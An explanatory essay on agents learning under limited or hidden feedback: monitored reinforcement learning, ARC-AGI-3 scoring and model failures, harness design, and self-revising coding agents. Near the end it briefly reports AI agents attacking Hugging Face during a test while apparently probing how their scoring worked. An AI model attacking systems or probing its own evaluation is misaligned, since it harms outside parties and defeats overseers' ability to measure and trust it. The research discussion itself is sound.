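A game can be hopeless even if the learner gets a lot of feedback. Bartók and colleagues describe one with two actions and six outcomes. For outcomes one to six, the first action's losses are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the second's are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The learner can identify the first four outcomes, but the last two produce the same signal. Suppose the first outcome occurs in 45% of rounds and the shared signal appears in the other 55%. If the signal always comes from outcome five, the first action is better by 0.45 × 5 − 0.55 × 3 = 0.6 per round. If it always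 comes from outcome six, the second action is better by 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 per round. The learner can't tell these two cases apart, so by the same reasoning as with the clerk, any learner has an expected regret of at least about 270 over 1,000 rounds in one of them.

If the clerk could pay a supervisor to check a single file, she would learn which world she was in. Being able to buy information can therefore make a hopeless problem solvable.

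### Paying to observe a reward

In all these games, the learner's choice in one round has no effect on the next. A reinforcement learning agent's actions do affect the situations it meets later, which makes it harder to judge when information is worth what the agent gives up to get it. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, let an agent choose whether to accept a penalty in order to see its reward. Seeing a reward is useful only if it may change the agent's later actions, so the agent has to consider many possible futures. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, found that computing this value exactly is intractable even for an agent that chooses repeatedly among several slot machines, and proposed heuristics instead.

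Sometimes an agent can see its reward only under certain conditions. A household robot, for example, may have to wait until its owner comes home, or work in a room with a sensor. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) modelled this by adding a *monitor* to the usual reinforcement learning model. The monitor has its own states and actions, and it determines whether the agent observes the reward. The agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that it couldn't see the reward. Its goal is still to maximise the true rewards, including those it can't see, together with any rewards or penalties from monitoring. A spill therefore counts against the robot equally whether or not its owner is home.

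Parisi and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with an agent that moves between three places, A, B and C, and can ask, without penalty, to see its reward on each move. A round trip between A and B brings −10 one way and +2 the other, a total of −8. A round trip between B and C brings +1 and −1, a total of 0. If the agent treats an unseen reward as zero, it can ask to see the +2 and decline to see the −10. Its observed reward then improves only because the −10 is left out, so it estimates that the trip between A and B earns 2 and keeps choosing it over the better trip between B and C.

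They then compared five ways of handling unseen rewards on three small grids. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, and in two of the grids it lost 10 for stepping on a penalty cell. In the two simpler grids, it could see its reward at any step by giving up 0.2. In the hardest one, it had to press a button to turn monitoring on or off, and it lost 0.2 for every step while monitoring was on. Each method was consistent, leading to the same behaviour in all 100 runs.

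An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero failed on all three grids, walking across penalty cells without asking to see the result. An agent that learned only from steps where it saw the reward also failed. It came to depend on monitoring, asking for it at every step where it could, and in the grid with the button it moved at random whenever monitoring was off. Two methods that kept separate estimates for the task and the monitor solved the simpler grids but not the one with the button.

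Only a *reward model* solved all three. The agent kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each place and used that average when the reward was hidden. Once it had seen a penalty, it avoided that cell even when the penalty was hidden. Parisi and colleagues proved that this method eventually finds the best policy if the agent can keep returning to every state, can sometimes observe each reward, and always gets either the true reward or ⊥.

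The agent also needs a reason to seek information. A common way to explore is *optimism*, treating anything untried as promising until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid with a small coin and a large coin, where the agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the small one because it is nearer. It never presses the button, because doing so carries a penalty and earns nothing by itself. The factory has the same difficulty with its fireworks, because the action that provides the information is never the best choice apart from that information.

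### Rewards that the agent never sees

Sometimes an agent can never observe certain rewards, whatever it does. Many possible worlds may then look the same to it but call for different behaviour. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having the agent look for the policy that would be best if every unobservable reward had the lowest possible value.

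This creates a dilemma, because an agent doesn't know at first which rewards it can't observe. If it is optimistic about a reward it has never seen, it may go on looking for it forever, and if it is pessimistic, it may never try to look. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, the agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen and adds a bonus to its other estimates that shrinks as it gains experience. In "observe" episodes, it tries to see rewards that it has not yet seen. After n unsuccessful attempts to observe a reward, it sets an upper limit on the probability of success at the next attempt:

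1 − e^(−β/n),

where β controls how cautious the agent is about giving up. With β = 3, for example, the limit is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100. As the limit falls, the agent has less reason to try there again. In the experiments, the number of "observe" episodes grew with the logarithm of the total, so the agent spent less and less of its time looking.

Kazemipour and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the number of steps in which the agent does noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability that the agent observes a reward. If ρ falls from 100% to 5%, the limit becomes 20 times as large.

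One of their test environments was a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. It also had cells whose reward, −10, the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to reach the treasure while avoiding those cells, even when monitoring revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. An earlier algorithm, Directed-E², kept entering them because it never corrected its initial random estimates of their value. When Kazemipour and colleagues gave the new algorithm the monitor's rules in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps on average. The new algorithm outperformed Directed-E² on 43 of 48 benchmarks and did about equally well on the other five.

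The cells in this grid were as bad as the agent assumed, so the test favoured pessimism. Kazemipour and colleagues also describe a choice between gold bars and a path that leads to either a snake or a treasure, where the agent can never observe the result of taking the path. The cautious agent takes the gold, and if the path leads to the treasure, it will never find out.

An agent can also guess an unseen reward from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. It gained 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. A neural network learned to predict unseen rewards from those the robot had seen. When the robot could give up 0.2 of reward per step to see its reward, it soon stopped doing so and watered almost as well as possible. A robot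 that treated unseen rewards as zero kept giving up the 0.2.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling next showed the robot its rewards only in the left half of the room. Its observations could not, in principle, establish whether it should water plants in the right half, because they would have been exactly the same if it should not. The robot still watered those plants properly, because its network predicted similar rewards for similar plants. The network's prediction error was almost identical in the two halves.

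Then they put cacti in the right half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot never saw this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different. The network's average squared error was now over two billion times as large for unseen rewards as for seen ones. Rewards in this task are small, so a ratio that large mainly means that the error for seen rewards was close to zero. The robot's accuracy on those rewards gave it no information about the cacti.

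To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting values. They repeatedly drew ten of these models and trained the robot to do well according to the ones that predicted the lowest reward. This time the left half contained both plants and cacti, and the right half also contained some unfamiliar plants. A robot with an ordinary reward model watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, although this varied widely between runs. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, and they watered the familiar plants slightly more often than the ordinary robot. If the unfamiliar plants need water, the cautious robots are giving them too little.

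### What real agents don't know

A learner in partial monitoring knows far more than most agents with an unstated objective. It knows the loss from every action under every outcome, and which signal it would see. One can apply the theory to an unknown goal by treating each possible goal as a different outcome, as in the two worlds of the clerk. But the agent would still need a complete list of possible goals and to know which signals each of them would produce. Without this knowledge, the guarantees about regret no longer apply. The hopeless cases remain hopeless, because if a better-informed agent could not tell two worlds apart, an agent that knows less cannot either. The less-informed agent may, however, have evidence that the feedback table leaves out, for example if it can infer a person's goal from what she does.

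Agents in monitored Markov decision processes can learn from experience when they are likely to see a reward. But the proofs assume that any reward the agent sees is the true one, and that the agent can tell a missing reward from a reward of zero. Parisi and colleagues use the three places A, B and C to show what can go wrong when the first assumption fails. If the monitor clips every reward to between −1 and 1, as is common in reinforcement learning, the −10 and the +2 become −1 and +1. The trip between A and B then looks as good as the one between B and C, even to an agent that watches every step.

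Agents that work for people may have to guess what silence means. Suppose a repair shop judges two methods by how many customers bring their machines back. With the first method, 20% of repairs fail and half of those customers return, so 10% of the machines come back. With the second, 40% of repairs fail but only a tenth of those customers return, so 4% come back. If the shop assumes that customers who stay away are satisfied, it will choose the worse method, and more repairs will make it more confident in that choice. To find out which method is better, it would have to call some of the customers who never came back.

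## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Players get less feedback than the repair shop got from its customers, but the feedback is always true. When a player does whatever the level requires, the next level begins. Until then, nothing on the screen reliably shows whether the player is getting closer.

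The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones add new rules or combine old ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes and movement.

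In the game ft09, for example, clicking on a square changes it to the next colour in a fixed order. Patterned tiles show which colours the squares around them must have, and the level ends when every square has the right colour. The player starts with 4,096 places to click and has to discover these rules.

The official prompt for language models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains only how to reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model receives each screen and the level it has reached, but not its score or an explanation of how the scoring works.

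### Winning and scoring well

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *Memento 3* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps a rulebook for each game, gives the score for a completed level as

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the number that a typical person needed on a first attempt. If the person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 100, the agent earns (10/100)², or 1%. In an official run it would earn nothing, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping the agent at five times the human median.

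An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

An agent can therefore win the game, as it was prompted to, and still score lower than an agent that doesn't win. An agent that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the person on each one scores 25%. One that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

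The agent thus faces two unstated standards. It can discover the win condition by meeting it, but it can't discover that its actions count against it, because it would see the same screens if they didn't. A model may guess that wasting moves is bad, but like the clerk who never hears whether she should have kept a file, it gets no feedback on that guess.

### Winning a level with a wrong theory

At launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% on the 55 *semi-private* games, which are unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test models. In May 2026, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 replays from two newer models, by OpenAI and Anthropic, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The study describes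 three patterns of failure but doesn't count how often each occurred.

The most common failure was to work out what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never inferred that it should use the two together to copy the picture in the top left corner. In cn04, it found a useful way to rotate and place shapes, but then wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap. It used changes in the top row of the screen as a proxy for progress, although they did not indicate any.

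The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, although ls20 is about changing a key so that it opens a door. Players can draw on familiar games and still succeed. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 64 people who thought aloud as they played the 25 public games. Analogies to things outside the game appeared in 26% of 144 successful human runs and in 22% of 119 successful runs by models with specialised harnesses. One person took an object for a pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and, unlike GPT-5.5, dropped the idea when it failed.

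Finally, a model could complete a level without learning the game. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus wrongly thought that a click teleported the character it was controlling, but it could still complete level 1, and did so in 37 actions. Level 2 required it to push things and match shapes. By then its theory had become "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game.

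Opus had completed level 1, but it was wrong about why. Under its theory, clicking an empty cell would make the character jump there. If a click instead selected a character, as seems likely, clicking an empty cell would have done nothing. Opus could have tested its theory by clicking one empty cell.

In another game, ar25, Opus began with a correct theory but did not keep it. By step 4 it had inferred that objects moved as mirror images, and it completed level 1. At step 227 it discovered that it could move the mirror's axis, which was the new rule in level 2. It then began to invent rules about punching holes.

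ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 tends not to commit to any theory, whereas Opus tends to commit to a wrong one. In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The comparison is weakened because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test. ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that asked for more explicit descriptions, which may have encouraged it to mention more ideas.

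### How much was memory and how much was inference

OpenAI argued in July 2026 that much of the fault lay in the official harness. It examined the attempts of its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 grids.

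OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past level 1.

Lost memory may explain what happened to Opus in ar25. If the harness had the same limit in May, it had dropped the moves from which Opus learned about the mirror long before step 227. Lost memory explains ka59 less convincingly, because Opus already had the wrong theory during the first 37 actions. Seeing its earlier reasoning might have helped Opus reconsider, but it might equally have made Opus hold on to the wrong theory longer.

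Later experiments with the same model show how much it could still improve after OpenAI had repaired its memory. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with their own harness, also called Schema. In the Schema harness, the model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next screen. The harness runs the program on every past move and lists the wrong predictions. The model can then search for a plan inside the program, without using up moves in the game. While the model carries out a plan, the harness compares each new screen with the prediction and stops the plan at the first mismatch.

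| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's version, which keeps reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Codex, which can also keep files and run code | 62.3% |
| Schema, which also tests theories and searches for plans | 96.7% |

Repairing the memory nearly tripled the score but accounted for only 25 of the 83 points between the first row and the last. The rest came from giving the model better ways to reason about what it remembered. This division is rough because the figures come from two teams and because Schema's gains also depend on memory, since it could not check a theory against past moves without a record of them.

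Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time, using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model wrote its theory in prose, 62.3% without checks against past moves, 59.2% without the planning tools, and 52.4% when the system didn't stop after a failed prediction.

Individual games show how each part helped. In ar25, the version without checks revised its theory about which piece was active. The revision improved its predictions for the current level but reduced the share of all past moves it predicted correctly from 97.7% to 65.2%. An agent that judged the revision by the current level alone would have counted it as an improvement. In ls20, an agent that didn't stop after failed predictions assumed it could refuel at the same place twice. It took another 42 actions after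 the first sign of trouble, returned to a used station and ran out of energy. On a later level of ls20, an agent without planning tools had a program that predicted all 252 past moves correctly, but it still needed 233 actions where the full system needed 65.

A model may also fail to use what its harness already provides. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) added one instruction encouraging a coding agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulties. A script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal, without any human reply. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points in the four configurations he tested. When the script also restarted failed levels, which the agent already had instructions to do, the agent closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to an agent built for these games. The models also used more computation, so part of the gain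 may have come from thinking longer. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the models revise the harness themselves.

### Finding what a theory leaves out

A theory can fit every past move and still be wrong about the next one. To choose between two such theories, the player has to try an action for which the theories predict different results, as with the triple 1-2-3 in Wason's task.

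It is harder to find a rule that none of the player's theories includes. *OPINE-World* handles this by keeping a count of what happens when the agent tries each action on each type of object in a given situation. If it has tried an action n times and the most common result occurred c times, the priority for trying it again is

1 − c/(1 + n).

Suppose clicking a red square has moved it 20 times out of 20. The priority is then 1 − 20/21, or about 0.05. If the square moved only 10 times out of 20, the priority is 0.52. After a single click, it is 0.5. The agent therefore favours both actions it has hardly tried and actions with mixed results. In a game without chance, mixed results mean that the agent has overlooked some difference between the situations, such as the colour of a neighbouring square, so the system looks for a difference that would explain them.

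With Opus 4.8, the full system scored 78.4% on the public games and completed 20 of the 25. Without the part that keeps these counts, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. In two games, the reduced version kept repeating similar moves and left other possibilities untested. Choosing some actions at random was a poor substitute and often disrupted good plans. With targeted exploration, the agent still sometimes investigated things that had nothing to do with winning, and it usually couldn't predict which ones these would be.

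People explore less systematically. When they were seeking information, about 41% of their actions tried something unfamiliar without a particular guess to test. Liu and colleagues put the figure for language models at 11%, but classed another 36% of the models' actions as a mixture of motives.

An agent can even complete many levels without a theory. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested such an agent on six games from a preview of the benchmark. It built a map of the distinct screens it had seen and the actions that led from one to another. It kept heading for the nearest screen with an action it hadn't tried, starting with actions on objects that stood out visually. In eight-hour runs, it completed a median of 30 out of 52 levels. On three of the games, with at most 4,000 actions per game, an agent that acted at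 random finished six levels, while the best entry based on a language model finished five.

The map is useful only if the same action on the same screen always leads to the same next screen. The agent also has to ignore the counter of remaining steps, or every screen would look new. A bug made the agent perform worse in the official test. The code didn't record an action as tried if it reset the level, so the agent sometimes kept repeating the same losing action. Even without the bug, the agent would do poorly under the present scoring, which penalises it for every action it tries. It also doesn't learn why it completed a level, so it starts a new map for the next level.

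### GPT-6 Astra

By the summer of 2026, specialised harnesses had come close to the maximum score on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July 2026 score of 100.0% for a system called Tycho, as reported by its developers. ARC Prize doesn't accept such results as evidence of general ability, because the public games are easier than the private ones and anyone can design a harness around them. To show that a perfect score doesn't require general ability, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

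In tests, a harness that researchers at Duke University built after seeing three of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. An average over several games can hide such a failure.

The clearest advance came on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize had kept unpublished. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on these games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended in July.

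Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the higher score depended on special software. This is a good reason not to compare 99.9% with another model's score on the Standard harness. But unlike a harness written for particular games, the Provider Adapter doesn't contain a strategy for playing them. Both scores describe what the model can do, under different memory conditions.

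The difference between the two harnesses suggests that memory was Astra's main limitation. With no additional reasoning effort, it scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. Astra presumably had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain probably came from a better record of the game. But GPT-5.6 Sol had still failed most of the public test after OpenAI improved its memory in a similar way, so Astra must also have been much better at inferring rules or planning, though these scores don't show which.

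ARC Prize found that Astra wrote notes for itself in a compact notation it had made up for each game. In s5i5, a game with movable arms of different colours, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is an ordered plan in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes recorded the length of each arm and the coordinates of the controls that changed it. In wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything. Such notes keep the information the model needs to predict the effect of its next move.

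Astra also checked its predictions explicitly when it could run code. ARC Prize tested it in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used a program called sync_state.py to compare its predictions with what it observed. Schema imposes this kind of check on a model, but Astra built the tools for it during the game. The examples don't show how much the check contributed to Astra's success, since ARC Prize didn't run Astra without the check.

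### What counts as human performance

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defines this baseline as the "upper-median best" player among those who completed the level, such as the third-best of four or five. Its post about Astra instead calls the baseline the median number of actions among those players.

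If five players completed a level, both definitions give the third-lowest action count. If four players completed it in 20, 30, 50 and 90 actions, the paper's rule gives 50, while the ordinary median is 40, halfway between 30 and 50. An agent that took 45 actions would beat the paper's baseline but not the ordinary median. Differences like this could affect close results, but they are unlikely to explain a lead as large as Astra's.

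More importantly, both definitions leave out people who never completed the level. ARC Prize gave each game to ten people and included it only if at least two completed every level. "Humans can solve 100%" of the games in this sense, but most individuals could not. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra did better than typical successful players, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person. But the people had no notepad and could not write programs, so Astra's results in PRO-LONG can't be fairly compared with theirs.

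### Why progress is easier to judge in these games

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an *artificial general intelligence*, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It notes that the games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and closed, meaning that each game has fixed rules and a definite end.

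Both properties make it easier for an agent to know whether it has improved. A single failed prediction proves that the agent's theory is wrong or incomplete, because chance cannot explain the failure. The methods of Rudakov and colleagues and of *OPINE-World* both rely on this, and neither would work in a game of chance without major changes. Because the rules are fixed, what the agent has learned also remains true.

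A completed level is also an accurate signal of success, because the agent has to meet the game's win condition and cannot earn it just by looking successful. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence that a model can discover a hidden goal when reaching it produces an unmistakable result, but much weaker evidence about work in which success is hard to recognise or the signal can be wrong.

Winning even these games does not guarantee that an agent understands the rules. Liu and colleagues studied 119 successful runs by language models and counted 593 occasions on which the model accepted a false conclusion about the rules. They found a later correction for 451 of these, but none for the other 142, or 24%. Some of these 142 errors may have concerned details that never mattered, and a model may have dropped others without writing it down. But an agent that completes a level on a false theory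 usually finds out only if a later level depends on the rule it got wrong, as in ka59, so it is unlikely to discover an error that remains after the last level.

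## Coding agents that rewrite their own programs

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the Atari game Breakout shows the player's score during play. An agent that writes a program to play Breakout can therefore measure every version by its score, but it still has to work out what to change.

Codex was in this position in the experiments that led Weng to coin the term "heuristic learning". According to *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng maintains EnvPool, a library of game environments, and wanted programs that took little compute and could play the games well enough to check that the environments worked. Codex, running on the language model GPT-5.4, wrote the programs, studied the results and edited the code. The language model's weights stayed the same, and Codex did not train a neural network to play the games.

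### Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The player scores points for each brick the ball breaks and loses a life for each missed ball. The maximum score is 864, for clearing two walls of bricks worth 432 points each.

Weng first asked Codex to write a strategy that solved the game, and the result was mediocre. The low score gave little guidance, because the program might have misread the screen, confused the controls or followed a bad strategy. Weng then asked Codex to repeat a cycle of testing the controls, writing code to locate the ball and paddle, playing full games, logging the results, recording videos, looking for the causes of failures, and editing and simplifying the program.

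An early version of the program scored 99 and the next scored 387. The second score was misleading. The program had become good at returning the ball, which seemed to be what mattered, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. Weng remarks that a person might have kept improving the accuracy of the returns, which would have left the ball on the same path.

Codex found the fault by examining a video of the game and a log of its last few dozen steps, then added a rule to break the loop. After 1,024 steps without a point, the program shifts its aim by up to 12 pixels, first to one side of the ball's predicted landing point and then to the other, which knocks the ball off its path. The score rose to 507.

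The next fault was that the paddle overshot fast, low balls. Codex made the program aim only three steps ahead in these cases, and the score jumped to 839. Many attempts to gain the last 25 points failed. Eventually Codex fixed a side effect of its earlier rule for breaking loops, which was pulling the paddle away from the ball late in the game. It made the sideways shift shrink as the ball approached, and the program then scored 864 in each of three games.

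The score was an accurate signal throughout, since the version that scored 507 really was better than the one that scored 387. But when the score stopped rising, Codex needed the video and the log to tell whether the program was aiming badly or had trapped the ball in a loop.

Weng did not repeat the experiment without those records, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, giving a coding agent either detailed replays of its program's practice matches or only the results. The agent produced a stronger program with replays than with results alone in all three games.

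Longer records do not always help, however. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model revised programs that play Atari games after seeing either a single step of play or a longer stretch. The longer stretch worked better in four games, including Breakout, where a single step could hardly reveal a loop. The single step worked better in the other four, perhaps because the model could revise the program more often.

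### Reporting the best run

Weng also had Codex write programs for 57 Atari games without human help. It made six attempts at each game, three using the screen and three using the console's memory. Weng converted the scores to a scale on which human performance counts as 1, and took the median over the games. The median was 0.83 with the better type of input for each game, and 1.18 with the best of the six attempts. Two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had medians of 0.80 and 0.98, so Codex beat the stronger version only when its best attempt at each game was counted. Weng notes that the comparison is not strict.

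Nie and colleagues got a similar result when they had a model improve a machine-learning program for a public prediction contest. The model started from either a single function or several. The best of five runs beat 87% of the contest's entries when the model started from several functions, and 73% when it started from one. But the average accuracy over the five runs was almost the same for both starting points, at 79.65% and 79.69%.

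A high score can also come from a program that works only in the situation where the agent developed it. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, one of Codex's attempts earned 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 long moves. Weng does not treat this as a general way to play, because the program cannot recover if something goes differently. Weng recommends testing programs from several random starting points and rerunning old tests after each change. These checks can show whether a program plays the same game reliably, but not whether what the agent learned helps it with other games.

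### Testing revisions on other games

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, by Jens Lehmann and Sahar Vahdati, studies agents that write and revise their own harness for ARC-AGI-3. Each language model wrote a harness using standard coding tools, then used it to play five development games. In each of two rounds of revision, the model received the scores, the costs and a record of play, and could change any part of the code. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all three versions on the development games and on 20 held-out games whose results the model never saw.

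They ran the process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 *lineages*, each consisting of an original harness and two revisions. The original harnesses scored about the same on the development games (26.1) and the held-out games (24.5). After two revisions, the development score had risen by an average of 8.42 points and the held-out score by 2.80, so an agent that looked only at its development games would have thought it had improved three times as much as it had.

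Even the smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −1.44 to 7.35, which is compatible with a useful improvement and with none. Fifteen lineages ended with a higher held-out score than they started with, and twelve with a lower one. The evidence that the development games exaggerated the improvement is stronger, since the two gains differed by 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77.

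In all 54 revisions, the models examined the results of particular games, made a change that those results supported, and produced a harness that ran. In one lineage with GPT-5.6 Sol, a revision that improved the harness's memory and its handling of action limits raised the held-out score from 29.2 to 53.6. In another Sol lineage, two revisions cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44.0 to 22.0. Costs fell in 18 of the 27 lineages, and half of these also scored lower. The instructions had asked for economical use of the model, so an agent could easily have mistaken the savings for progress.

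The models could have kept the version they started from, but none ever did. Every revision added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if each lineage had used one of its three versions according to a fixed rule:

| Version used | Average held-out gain | Lineages worse than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 0 | 0 |
| Second revision | 2.80 | 12 |
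| Highest development score | 4.53 | 5 |
| Highest held-out score | 6.13 | 0 |

Choosing by development score would have kept the original harness in nine lineages. The development scores exaggerated the gains but were useful for deciding which version to keep. The interval for the 4.53 points, from 0.81 to 8.68, excludes zero. But Lehmann and Vahdati thought of choosing by development score only after seeing the results, so the rule needs a fresh test.

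In the last row, the held-out scores were used to choose a version, so they include whatever luck helped that version win. The 6.13 points are therefore no longer a fair estimate of how it would do on new games.

The harnesses still had plenty of room to improve. With Opus 5 at the higher of two effort settings, they averaged 40 on the held-out games after two revisions. Tycho, which people had helped to develop, reached its perfect score with the same model and setting. Part of Tycho's advantage may come from its developers using all the public games to choose between designs.

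### How large a gain luck can produce

To measure how much scores vary by chance, Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times on the 20 held-out games. The scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with an average of 48.5 and a standard deviation of 3.99.

Suppose an agent tries ten revisions that make no difference at all, runs each one once, and keeps the revision with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

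1.54 × 3.99 ≈ 6.1.

The agent would typically find an apparent gain of about 6 points among ten worthless revisions. In the ten real runs, the best score was 6.8 points above the average even though the harness was identical each time. With a hundred worthless revisions, the expected apparent gain would rise to about 10 points, so an agent that tries more revisions can end up more mistaken about its progress. Rerunning the best-scoring revision would expose the error, because its expected score is the same as the original's.

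Small real gains are hard to detect because the difference between single runs of two versions has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, by the same calculation as for the web-browsing agents. A revision that is truly 3 points better would therefore score lower about 30% of the time.

The number of runs that each version needs is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true gain. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With σ = 3.99 and δ = 3, n comes to about 28. The harness in the example cost about $8 per game to run, so 28 runs of each version on 20 games would cost roughly $9,000, just to check one revision. These figures assume that other harnesses vary as much as this one. Harnesses that score close to zero probably vary much less.

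Repeated runs help keep an agent from mistaking luck for improvement, but a harness whose rules suit only its practice games would do well in every rerun of those games. To know that it has improved more generally, the agent also needs a held-out test, with enough runs or enough different tasks to average out luck.

The scoring also has to be out of the agent's reach. In July 2026, AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked.

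### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code, including the code it uses for editing. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and picks one as a parent, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. It then usually picks a task that the parent failed. A language model reads the record of the failure and proposes an improvement, and the parent makes the change to its own code. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the best score in the archive rose from 20% to 50%.

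Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested whether the agent learned from its failures, using the published logs of six runs, some on a second benchmark of programming exercises. The system had picked the failed task that prompted each revision at random, so he could compare that task with the others the parent had failed. Suppose a parent failed 20 tasks and its revised version solves 3 of them. If the task that was picked did not influence the revision, it has a 3/20, or 15%, chance of being among the three.

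Adding up these chances over 145 revisions gives 16.4 expected repairs, but only 12 revisions (8.3%) repaired the failure that had prompted them. The repair rate for the parents' other failures was 11.6%, and the difference is within the range of chance. If the feedback had raised the repair rate by eight percentage points, the test would have had an 89% chance of detecting it. The feedback is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect, though it may have had a small one.

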